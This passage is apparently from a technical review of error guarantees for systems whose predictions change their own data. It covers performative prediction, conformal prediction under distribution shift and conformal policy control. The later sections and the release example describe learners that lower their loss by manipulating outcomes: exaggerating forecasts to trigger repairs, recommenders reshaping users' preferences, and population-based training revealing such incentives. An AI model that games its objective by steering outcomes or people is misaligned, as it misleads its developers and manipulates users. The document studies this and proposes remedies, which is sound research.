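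K29 finds its zero by the same continuity argument that settled the one-number case in 1954. But in K29 the forecaster builds the continuous function from past records, so the world's reaction to the forecast need not be continuous.

This gives a guarantee about forecasts already made. To get one about future forecasts, Perdomo keeps the n forecasting rules that the algorithm used in n rounds and draws one at random for each new person. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test then comes out within

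Regret(n)/n + 4·√( (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where |C| is the number of tests and Regret(n) is the algorithm's largest accumulated error on any of them. The proof uses the same kind of martingale argument as the one for mixtures of models. Since the regret is of order √n, the whole bound is of order 1/√n, the same rate as for estimating an ordinary average.

K29's guarantee can be weak in practice, especially for small groups. For 100 tests at 95% confidence, its bound is about 0.21 after 10,000 people and 0.021 after a million. The bound averages over everybody, so dividing it by a group's share of the population gives the bound on that group's average error. After a million people, this allows an average error of about 10 percentage points for a group that makes up a fifth of the population, and any error at all for one that makes up 1%. K29 also requires tests that vary continuously with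 the forecast. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) removes that restriction by randomising each forecast as it is made, and the accumulated error is still of order √T.

Perdomo's result assumes that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts affect outcomes but not inputs. A forecast about a patient may change the treatment and so the disease, but it cannot change the patient's age or smoking history. The assumption fails when loan applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score, because their finances are inputs to the forecast. The result also assumes that one person's forecast does not affect another person's outcome, which rules out cases where one driver's forecast puts another driver in a traffic jam.

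### Calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can meet this standard and still be useless. His construction has no features, and the outcome is 1 with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, because the true probability is always one percentage point away. But a forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, since the errors of +0.01 and −0.01 cancel. As the second number approaches 0.5, the forecaster comes arbitrarily close to passing every bounded test that is continuous in p.

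| Forecast | Chance that the outcome is 1 | Calibration error | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.25 | 26% | 0.01 | 0.1925 |
| Always 0.49 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.2501 |
| 0.5 or just above, at random | about 50% | almost 0 | about 0.25 |
| Always 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The nearly perfect forecaster has a loss of 0.25, which equals the variance of a fair coin, so its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. This is also almost the highest possible loss. Perdomo says the loss peaks at a forecast of 0.5, but his formula gives a maximum of 0.2501, at forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. The stable model that Miller and colleagues constructed was also the worst in its range, but this forecaster has passed a much more demanding set of tests as well.

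Calibration error differs little between the rows of the table. Every forecast in this world is within one percentage point of the truth, so an auditor who tolerates errors of that size would approve all of them. Yet removing that last point of error raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.25. An auditor who tabulated the two random forecasts separately could in principle detect the one-point errors, but would need about 10,000 outcomes for each.

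Always forecasting 0 explains no variance either, but its loss is low because it leaves almost no variance in the outcome to explain. Always forecasting 1 does equally well, although it leads to the opposite outcome 99% of the time. If the outcome is a heart attack, the choice between these forecasts matters greatly, but squared loss does not distinguish between them. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such settings has to steer outcomes as well as predict them, and notes that a developer can write a loss function that directly rewards the preferred outcome.

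### When a trial misleads about the population

Perdomo's forecaster learns from people who react just as later people will, but the people in a trial may differ from those who come later. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a developer can trust a model whose predictions change the sample it was trained on, the wider population or both. One of its examples is a navigation app that a company tests on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

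Suppose first that only the sample reacts. The company retrains the app on test drivers who have changed their routes, while drivers elsewhere have not seen it. Rodemann and colleagues bound the model's excess risk, which is how much worse it does on the unaffected population than the best available model. One part of the bound shrinks as the sample size n grows. The other part depends on m/n, the share of the sample that reacts in each round. If that share stays fixed, the bound never reaches zero, however large the sample. The second part also grows with each retraining on the altered sample, exponentially if the reactions are strong enough.

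If the population reacts as well, the developer has to allow for a second shift after release. Rodemann and colleagues estimate the share of the population that will react from the share of the sample that did, plus a margin for chance. The estimate assumes that the trial users are a random sample, which San Francisco drivers are not. It also doesn't show how people will react. In the worst case, the test drivers trust the app and make its predictions come true, while everybody else does the opposite.

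Suppose the model's loss is 0.20 in both groups before anyone reacts, and reactions can raise or lower it by up to 0.05. The loss could then be 0.15 in the trial and 0.25 in the release. This gap of 0.10 is twice the largest change either reaction could cause alone, and the corresponding term in the bound contains the same factor of two. In Perdomo's analysis, the error shrinks to zero with more data because his assumptions exclude this case.

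Rodemann and colleagues conclude from the bounds that the developer gets the best guarantee by releasing the original model, fitted before anybody reacted, and using the later rounds of the trial only to estimate how many people react. A retrained model may still perform better, even though its guarantee is weaker. The theorems also require a strongly convex loss, which excludes most neural networks.

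Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. An employment agency might predict who will stay unemployed and offer those people training, which would help them find work and make the predictions wrong. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. Treating those changes as reactions to a model, the researchers calculate with 95% confidence that the model's logistic loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most about 0.3 nats. For comparison, giving everyone a 50% chance results in a loss of 0.69 nats. The calculation uses a square root, but their formula requires a fourth root when there are four features. Correcting this raises the bound to about 0.49 nats.

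They present the exercise only as an illustration, since the records do not show what any model predicted or whether a prediction caused any of the changes. In a second exercise, they simulated the training programme, assigning between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers to training and assuming that it always worked. By their formula, the part of the bound due to reactions is already 5.6 nats when 1% receive training. Their limits on the model's parameters and features already keep its loss to at most about 5.3 nats, so the bound adds no information. The theorems show that a trial can be misleading, but these data do not show how often that happens.

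### Forecasts about the learner itself

These results apply when a company forecasts how its own learning system will behave and then acts on the forecast. Suppose a new version of an agent would fail on 10% of tasks, and the company delays its release for repairs whenever the forecast failure rate is above 5%. Repairs bring the rate down to 2%. Any forecast above 5% then leads to a rate of 2%, and any other forecast leads to a rate of 10%, so no forecast is correct. If the company instead increased its repair effort gradually as the forecast rose, then by the 1954 argument some forecast would be correct.

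Random forecasts restore accuracy only on average. If the forecaster announces 5% with probability 3/8 and a figure just above 5% otherwise, the average failure rate is 5%, as forecast. But each version the company releases fails either 10% or 2% of the time. The statistical guarantee is also of little use when there are few events. After 20 releases, Perdomo's bound at 95% confidence is above 1 even for a single test, so it permits an error of any size.

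Forecasts about individual tasks are more promising, because an agent may handle millions of them. The algorithm guarantees calibration over past forecasts even if an adversary picks both the inputs and the outcomes, so the guarantee holds when the agent chooses its own tasks and changes as it learns. It extends to future tasks only if they keep coming from the same distribution and the agent keeps responding to them in the same way. An agent that is still learning can violate both conditions, in which case perfect calibration on past tasks does not guarantee calibration on future ones.

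The learner may also be the forecaster. Developers would normally train it with a proper scoring rule, such as squared loss, under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. When the report does affect the outcome, the forecaster can also gain by making the outcome more predictable, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains. In the release example, a learner that minimised squared loss on individual tasks would announce a failure rate just above 5%, which would trigger repairs that reduced the actual rate to 2%. Its loss would be about 0.02, against at least 0.09 if the company released the agent unrepaired. The exaggerated forecast makes the agent safer here only because rare failures are easier to predict than occasional ones. If failures were already more common than successes, the learner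 could lower its loss by making them more common still.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider a way to remove this incentive. If R(p) is the chance of the outcome after a forecast of p, the slope of the expected squared loss is

2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p).

The second term is the learner's reward for influencing the outcome. A stop-gradient removes this term by making the training program treat the outcome as fixed when it calculates the slope. The remaining term is zero only where p = R(p), so training can settle only on a forecast that is correct once announced. In the bank example, it would settle on 0 or 100%, depending on where the learner started. In the release example, no such forecast exists. Training would raise any forecast below 5% and lower any above it, so the forecasts would hover around the cutoff, and tiny fluctuations would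 determine whether the company repaired the agent.

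## Error guarantees for agents that choose their own data

The developer of an agent that changes its own policy can use the agent's program to find the probability of each action under both the old policy and the new one, whereas a traffic forecaster has to discover how drivers will react to a forecast. Statisticians have used these action probabilities to derive error guarantees for agents that choose their own data. Most of the guarantees build on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to calculate a range for the next outcome.

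### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a model estimates the cost of car repairs. Its developer takes 99 repairs that were not used in training and records the size of the model's error on each. The developer picks the 90th smallest error, say $40, and predicts that the hundredth repair will cost within $40 of the model's estimate. The probability that this range contains the true cost, called its coverage, is at least 90%.

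To see why, imagine someone who knows all 100 errors but doesn't know which one belongs to the new repair. If the repairs are exchangeable, each error is equally likely to be the new one, so there is a 90% chance that the new error is among the 90 smallest and therefore no larger than $40. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model makes larger errors and so produces a wider range.

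The argument relies on exchangeability only to give each of the 100 errors the same weight, 1/100. The weighted methods described below change these weights for data that are not exchangeable and keep the rest of the argument.

The 90% is an average over all repairs and all possible sets of past repairs. If one repair in nine is difficult, the range could cover 95% of the routine repairs and only 50% of the difficult ones.

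### Reweighting a log for a new policy

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to choose the weights under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs changes. The likelihood ratio w(x) is the probability of input x under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Past case i gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new) ).

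The developer adds up the weights, starting with the smallest error, until the total reaches 90%, and the error at that point sets the range. The new case's error is unknown, so the developer treats it as infinitely large. If the new case has more than 10% of the weight, the range is infinite.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates the method with two groups whose frequencies change. The agent that raised its use of the risky action B from 1% of cases to 50% fits this pattern. A log of 1,000 cases under the old policy contains about ten uses of B, two of which failed, and about five failures through other actions. B's likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the ratio for everything else is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. The weights sum to 1,000, so the estimated failure rate under the new policy is

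(2 × 50 + 5 × 0.505) / 1,000 ≈ 10.25%,

which is also the true rate. But almost all of this estimate comes from the two failures of B. In about 11% of such logs, all ten uses of B would have gone well, and the estimate would have been 0.25%.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that weighting reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage less reliable. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 40, so the 1,000 logged cases are about as informative as 40 cases from the new policy.

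The same weights determine whether a conformal range is finite. A 90% range for the cost of a new case is infinite if that case has more than 10% of the total weight. A new case in which the agent takes B has 50/1,050 of the weight, or 4.8%, so the range is finite. With only 400 logged cases, it would have about 11%, and the range would be infinite.

Weights become far more uneven when an outcome depends on a long sequence of actions, because the ratio for the sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps. If the new policy makes each of 100 actions 1.1 times as probable as before, the whole sequence becomes about 13,800 times as probable. The effective sample size depends on the weights of all the sequences. Suppose each of the 100 steps offers two actions that the old policy took equally often. If the new policy takes them 55% and 45% of the time, the effective sample size is 37%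 of the log. If it takes them 75% and 25% of the time, the developer needs about five billion logged sequences for each effective one.

If the old policy never took B, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero, so reweighting gives no estimate at all.

### When past data decide the next input

These weights assume that the new input is independent of the past data, which is false if a model trained on those data chose the input. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their example is an engineer who measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to design a new protein with a higher predicted value. The model's errors on the old proteins are a poor guide to its error on the new one, because the engineer chose the new protein for its high predicted value, which may be an overestimate.

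Fannjiang and colleagues correct the weights by treating each old protein in turn as if it were the new one. They retrain the model on all the other proteins, including the actual new one, and calculate how probable it is that the engineer's procedure would then have designed the old one. The old protein's weight is this probability divided by its original probability. The new protein's true value is unknown, so they repeat the calculation for each possible value and keep the values that fit.

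In their tests with 96 training proteins and 111 possible values, doing this directly would mean training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, needs only 97 because its predictions change linearly with the assumed value. Alternatively, the engineer can train on half of the data and use the other half only to measure errors. Once the trained model is fixed, the second half and the new protein are independent, so the ordinary covariate-shift weights apply. However, the model learns from fewer proteins.

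The engineer knows the probabilities because she wrote the design procedure. In the tests, the probability of designing a protein was proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), with λ between 0 and 6. At λ = 6, the procedure was about 400 times as likely to pick one protein as another whose predicted brightness was one unit lower. A high λ favours proteins with high predicted brightness, but these tend to be far from the training data, where the weights are large and the ranges are wide.

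### A guarantee for any distribution

Prinster and colleagues proved in 2024 that conformal prediction can be extended to any joint probability density f, including one in which every case depends on all earlier cases. Given the n + 1 cases without their order, the probability that case i came last is

pᵢ = (sum of f over the orderings that put case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

A conformal range that uses these weights has the required coverage. Under exchangeability, every ordering has the same density, so each weight is 1/(n + 1), as in the repair example.

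The theorem is hard to apply in practice for two reasons. First, the computation involves every ordering of the n + 1 cases, and there are (n + 1)! of them, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 20 past cases and a new one. Second, the forecaster must know f, and people use conformal prediction largely because they don't know it.

An agent that picks its own inputs largely avoids the second difficulty. For such an agent, f is the product of the probability that the agent would choose each input, given what it had seen so far, and the probability of each outcome given its input. If the outcome probabilities for each input stay the same throughout, reordering the cases doesn't change their product, so that product cancels out of the fraction and leaves only the agent's choice probabilities.

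The computation is smaller but still large. If an agent starts with 32 random cases and chooses five more, finding the exact weights requires a calculation over about 52 million arrangements. Prinster and colleagues cut this to 1,332 by considering only the two most recent choices. The guarantee covers only the exact weights, so they tested the approximation in experiments. In five steps of simulated protein design, the approximation kept coverage above the target even where ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method fell below it. With a neural network, coverage held for ten steps when they considered the last three or four choices, but some ranges were infinite.

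### Choosing how far a policy may change

These methods measure the uncertainty of a policy somebody has already chosen. Developers usually want to use the measurements to choose a policy, which introduces the same kind of bias as keeping the best scorer on a test set. Decision theorists call this bias the optimiser's curse. Suppose 20 candidate policies each fail in 10% of cases, and a developer tests each on 100 separate cases and accepts any that fails at most 5 times. Each candidate has about a 6% chance of passing, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one passes.

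Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build the choice into the guarantee. The developer needs a safe policy whose expected loss is already below the tolerance α, a log of its actions and losses, and an optimised policy that may be unsafe. The agent then uses a mixture of the two, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

min( new probability, β × safe probability ).

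The cap β limits the likelihood ratio. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. The developer starts with a small β and raises it step by step, stopping just before the estimated loss exceeds α. To estimate the loss at each step, the developer reweights the safe policy's log and adds one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.

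In the action-B example, suppose the tolerance is a 5% failure rate and the log contains two failures among ten uses of B. The search stops at a cap of about 9.2. The agent can apply the cap by drawing actions from the optimised policy, which proposes B half the time. When it draws B, it accepts it with a probability of 18% and otherwise draws again. B then makes up about 16% of its actions, and the true failure rate is 3.5%.

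The result depends heavily on luck in the ten uses of B:

| Failures in ten uses of B | Share of such logs | Permitted share of B | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | almost 50% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 9% or less | 2.3% or less |

The failure rate averages about 4.4% across all these logs, which is within the tolerance. But it exceeds 5% in 38% of the logs and is about twice the tolerance in 11%.

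Prinster and colleagues' theorem bounds the average. If M is the largest possible loss, the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, M − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the cap would change, on average and in relative terms, if a different case replaced one of those in the log. This extra term can be large. With α = 5%, M = 1 and ε = 10%, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem also assumes exact weights over all orderings. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat the log as independent draws from the average of all past policies, and they estimate the largest weight from a sample.

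### Results on medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The first experiment tested the calibration method without changing any agent's policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into individual claims, and a filter removed claims with low confidence scores to keep the proportion of false claims among the rest from exceeding a target. A stricter filter can raise this proportion if it removes a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones, which violates an assumption of the earlier method. Across 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average proportion of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two alternative methods did. GPT-3.5-Turbo also decided which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those judgements.

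The second experiment tested active learning, in which a model picks the cases it learns from, usually those where its predictions are least certain. The model started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time. Prinster and colleagues marked some records as infeasible, mostly unusual ones that a model choosing by uncertainty would tend to pick. Policy control kept infeasible choices to the target α of 20% on all three datasets, which covered robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The model's prediction error still fell, in some cases further than without the limit.

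The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial scoring function rejected some of them as infeasible. Over 20 rounds of training towards higher scores, the share of infeasible proposals from the uncontrolled model rose to more than 80%. Policy control kept this share at the chosen tolerance while scores continued to improve. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations.

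A 60% tolerance is reasonable when a failure wastes only one test. A hospital would need a much lower tolerance, and the closer the tolerance is to the safe policy's own failure rate, the less the agent can depart from that policy. In both experiments with a changing policy, the constraints were artificial and the rules that determined the outcomes never changed, so the results support using the approximate weights but don't show how often real deployments meet the theorem's assumptions.

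### Limiting the chance of an unsafe policy

A developer who deploys one policy may care less about the average over possible logs than about the 38% chance of exceeding the tolerance. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep that chance below a chosen level δ in every round. They estimate the risk of every policy on a finite list and add a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate on the list. The agent may use any policy whose estimate plus margin is below the tolerance. If no policy qualifies, it returns to one known to be safe.

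They also replace the sum over orderings with a faster approximation, which starts from a table with a row for each policy the agent has used or might use next and a column for each case. Each entry is the probability that the policy would take the action in that case. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1, and the last row then gives the weights for the candidate policy.

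One test, on breast cancer diagnosis, set a 4% limit on missed cancers and allowed at most a 10% chance of exceeding it. The agent began with 50 cases and gained 20 in each round. Over 500 runs, the method met its target and had a lower risk than the alternatives. It also had the lowest risk in a stock-picking task and a test of safety questions for language models. In the language-model test, however, the sequence of models was fixed in advance, so the data never influenced the next policy.

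The guarantee is asymptotic, so the chance of exceeding the tolerance is certain to be at most δ only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. It also requires that every policy give every action a positive probability and that the policies collecting the data stabilize over time. These conditions are least likely to hold early in training, when the agent's behaviour changes fastest and the log is shortest.

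### Guarantees for the long-run average

A forecaster can avoid all assumptions about the data by accepting a weaker guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every case, widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success. If aₜ is the miss rate that the forecaster aims for in round t, α is the target and η is the step size, then

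aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. If aₜ falls below 0, the forecaster predicts every possible outcome and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the forecaster predicts nothing and must miss. So aₜ always stays between −η and 1 + η.

Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the average miss rate differs from α by (a₁ − a_{T+1})/(ηT). With α and a₁ at 10% and η at 0.01, the forecaster misses at most 11.1% of the first 1,000 cases and at most 10.11% of the first 10,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of data, including one that an agent creates in response to the forecasts.

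But the guarantee doesn't cover the next case. A forecaster who gives nine infinite ranges and then an empty one has exactly 90% coverage, even though the ranges contain no information. If an agent tries a new action in 5% of cases, the forecaster could miss all of them and still meet a 10% error target. In Prinster and colleagues' 2024 active-learning experiments, adaptive conformal inference was among the methods that fell below the target coverage, while the weighted method stayed above it for 70 steps.

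Guarantees over shorter periods need further assumptions. Gibbs and Candès derived one that requires data from a hidden Markov model (a process driven by an unseen changing state), a forecaster who knows the size of the shift, and a model that is never retrained. The last condition excludes a system that is still learning. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three conditions, but its bound on short-term coverage holds only if coverage changes smoothly as the forecaster adjusts the range.

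More recent methods adapt faster without strengthening the basic guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also adjusts past calculations as new data arrive, but its coverage theorem still concerns the average over infinitely many cases. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) examines how much extra prediction error a forecaster may incur by requiring the right long-run coverage. It also notes that the error cutoff converges to its correct value if the steps shrink suitably and the errors are independent draws from one distribution. A learning system that keeps changing its data doesn't meet the condition on the errors.

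### Known probabilities and overlap

The weighted methods give stronger guarantees than the adaptive ones, but only if the developer knows the probability of each action under each policy. If the developer has to estimate the likelihood ratios, the estimation error invalidates the exact guarantee. Prinster and colleagues note that the ratios are hard to estimate when there are many possible actions.

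A language model gives a probability for each token, or piece of text, so its developer can calculate the probability of a complete answer by multiplying the token probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the probability of an action is harder to calculate, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same action and the developer would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. The developer can avoid this sum by treating the reasoning and the action as one long action, but the likelihood ratio is then a product over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

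Large ratios use up the allowed failure rate even if the log covers every action. In the example with 100 steps and ratios of 1.1, policy control has to allow for a hypothetical worst-case sequence with a weight of 13,800. With 10,000 logged sequences, that sequence alone has 58% of the total weight, so the estimated failure rate is at least 58%. The developer then has to lower the cap even if no logged sequence failed.

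Overlap can also exist in theory but be too small to be useful. If the safe policy takes an action once in a million cases, a log of 1,000 cases will almost certainly not contain it. If an optimised policy takes that action in 10% of cases, the action's weight is 100,000, so the imaginary worst case has about 99% of the total weight. If the safe policy never takes an action, β times its safe probability is zero at any cap, so the controlled agent never takes it either. This keeps the guarantee valid but prevents the agent from trying anything completely new.

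### When the world reacts to the new policy

The weighted methods also assume that each action has the same consequences as before. Suppose B fails more often when the agent uses it heavily, perhaps because attackers learn to exploit it, and its failure rate rises from 20% to 40%. The agent's overall failure rate under the new policy is then about 20%, but the estimate from the reweighted log is still 10% because the log was recorded before the attackers adapted. Policy control also assumes that the distribution of situations the agent faces stays the same. Monitoring after deployment can detect a change in that distribution, but only once the change has begun.

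Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, allow the distribution of losses to shift in response to the decisions made, provided it shifts gradually. Their method adjusts a single threshold λ, where a higher value is safer. They assume that when λ moves by r, this distribution moves by at most γr. In their main example, a lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is below 1 − λ and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

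The lender starts with a threshold that approves nobody automatically and then lowers it in steps. Before each step, the lender collects n cases under the current threshold and looks for the lowest new threshold at which

observed loss + sampling margin + τ × (old threshold − new threshold) ≤ α.

The observed loss is the loss the new threshold would have produced on the current cases. The last term allows for applicants' reactions, and τ must be at least γ. If α is 0.3, τ is 1.4 and the first two terms add up to 0.2 at the current threshold, the lender can lower the threshold by at most 0.07 before collecting new data. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold along the way keeps the expected loss below α. The loss at the final threshold is also close to α, so the lender is not needlessly cautious.

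They tested this on a set of credit records in which half the people had fallen seriously behind on payments. The loss was the proportion of all applicants who were automatically approved and then fell behind. They set α to 30% and δ to 10%. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 whenever that would get them approved. With 2,000 cases per round, the method kept the loss below the limit whenever τ was at least γ, and also for some smaller values of τ. They calculated the sampling margin using the central limit theorem, which gives only an approximation for a finite sample.

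In a second, more demanding test, Li and colleagues controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses. Focusing on a tenth of the cases multiplies the required allowance for reactions by ten, so τ had to be about 2 when γ was about 0.2. They also raised the sample to 10,000 cases per round, because only 6.4% of the borrowers had fallen behind.

The main difficulty is choosing τ. Li and colleagues could measure γ, which was at most 1.38 in the first test, because they had programmed the applicants' reactions. A real lender has to set τ before the first step, when nobody has reacted yet, and would have to rely on knowledge of similar markets. The total loss can change gradually even if individuals react suddenly, as it did in the simulation, where applicants changed abruptly but at different thresholds. If many applicants react at the same threshold, for instance because a website publishes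 it, the loss can jump, and then no finite τ is large enough.

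## Experiments on learners that gain by changing their inputs

A learner can score better because of its effect on its data, which the guarantees in the last section treat as a by-product of its choices. For example, a recommender that makes its users' tastes more predictable will make fewer errors, even if its designers only wanted it to learn the tastes users already had. Krueger, Maharaj, Legg and Leike pointed out in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, that changing the training method can lead a learner to exploit this effect. The 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues tested the idea on two very simple tasks and a simulated news service.

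### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn that behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. They call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed.

A news recommender, for example, could raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. This incentive is present whenever some users are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden if the training method only compares each prediction with the click that follows, because the loss of a user shows up later. A method that compares whole recommenders after weeks of use could reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not act on the incentive, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive people away.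 A forecaster who sees no sign of a recommender driving users away therefore can't tell whether the incentive is absent, hidden or not yet acted on.

### A prediction that makes the next one easier

The supervised test has no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The first number always has variance 1. The second has variance σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the first number was above 0.5, in which case the second number is zero.

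Predicting c for the first number gives an expected loss of 1 + c², so predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss compared with predicting 0. It also lowers the expected loss at the next step by σ², so it reduces the average loss in the long run if σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero for both numbers has an average loss of 2. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first has an average loss of about 2.25 at the first step and 1.25 from then on.

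Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this gain. It adjusts the prediction according to the slope of the current loss. That slope averages 2c, so the adjustments push c towards zero. The gain is a lower loss at the next step, but the training program doesn't compute how that loss depends on the earlier prediction.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

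| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to value only its current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it gives up current reward to improve the conditions it will meet later.

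### What an outer loop changes

Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but large populations now often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an exceptional learner to copy, and with smaller values of T, which allow more rounds of copying.

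An outer loop can find the gain because it compares results over a longer period. But population-based training failed even with an interval of a single step, so there must also be another reason. Krueger and colleagues sketch an example in which five agents cooperate until one starts to defect. The defector earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the cooperators. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. From the third round on, both defectors earn −1/2 and the other three agents earn 0, so the outer loop begins to replace defectors with cooperators. If nothing else changes, all five are cooperating again by the sixth round. The outer loop selects agents with high current rewards, and a high current reward is evidence that the agent cooperated before.

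Two further experiments distinguished between these explanations. When the outer loop was a reinforcement learner rewarded for the total over the interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The other experiment had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Because the agent tends to repeat its actions, it mostly receives 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. An occasional defection after cooperating earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defection, but a run of defections lowers it again.

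In three of the five Q-learning runs that the paper plots, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated and the rest learned to defect. Cooperation also depended on a contrived start, in which Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting and being punished for it, and set the initial state to cooperation. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can reveal an incentive without an outer loop, but not that it commonly does.

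The most important comparison for forecasting is between plain and population-based training. A developer who had tested the plain learner would have seen an almost perfect record. A forecast extrapolated from that record would have failed as soon as the developer added the outer loop, even though the task and the objective were the same.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those of plain learners, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one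 step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

The remedy failed in the simulated news service. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender chooses an article for the top position. The user's interest in that type of article always rises (concept shift), and user types that like what they see visit more often (covariate shift). Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made them change users' interests and the mix of users faster. In a typical run, one type of user made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

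More accurate recommenders might change their users more just because they show each user the same topic more often, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than plain training below about 60% accuracy and more shift above it. A forecaster who had studied only the less accurate recommenders would have concluded that population-based training reduced shift.

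Context swapping slowed learning in the plain recommenders and made little difference to the shift under population-based training. The copies of the service start with identical users, but each recommender changes its own users, so the copies become different and a recommender that suits one may not suit another.

### Drift without an incentive

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the news simulation is an extremely crude picture of reality and that they built the shift into it. The results held only if the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The experiments show that an outer loop can increase shift, but they can't measure how much real recommenders change people.

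In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation with a different remedy. When the outer loop chose which recommenders to copy, it scored them on the clicks they would have received if users' preferences had not responded to them. One version kept preferences as they were at the start, and another let them evolve as they would under random recommendations. Recommenders therefore could not raise their scores by changing users' preferences. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary population-based training, and the recommenders were about as accurate. Context swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

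Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Shift therefore persists even after the incentive to cause it is removed, so a forecaster still has to measure how users respond.

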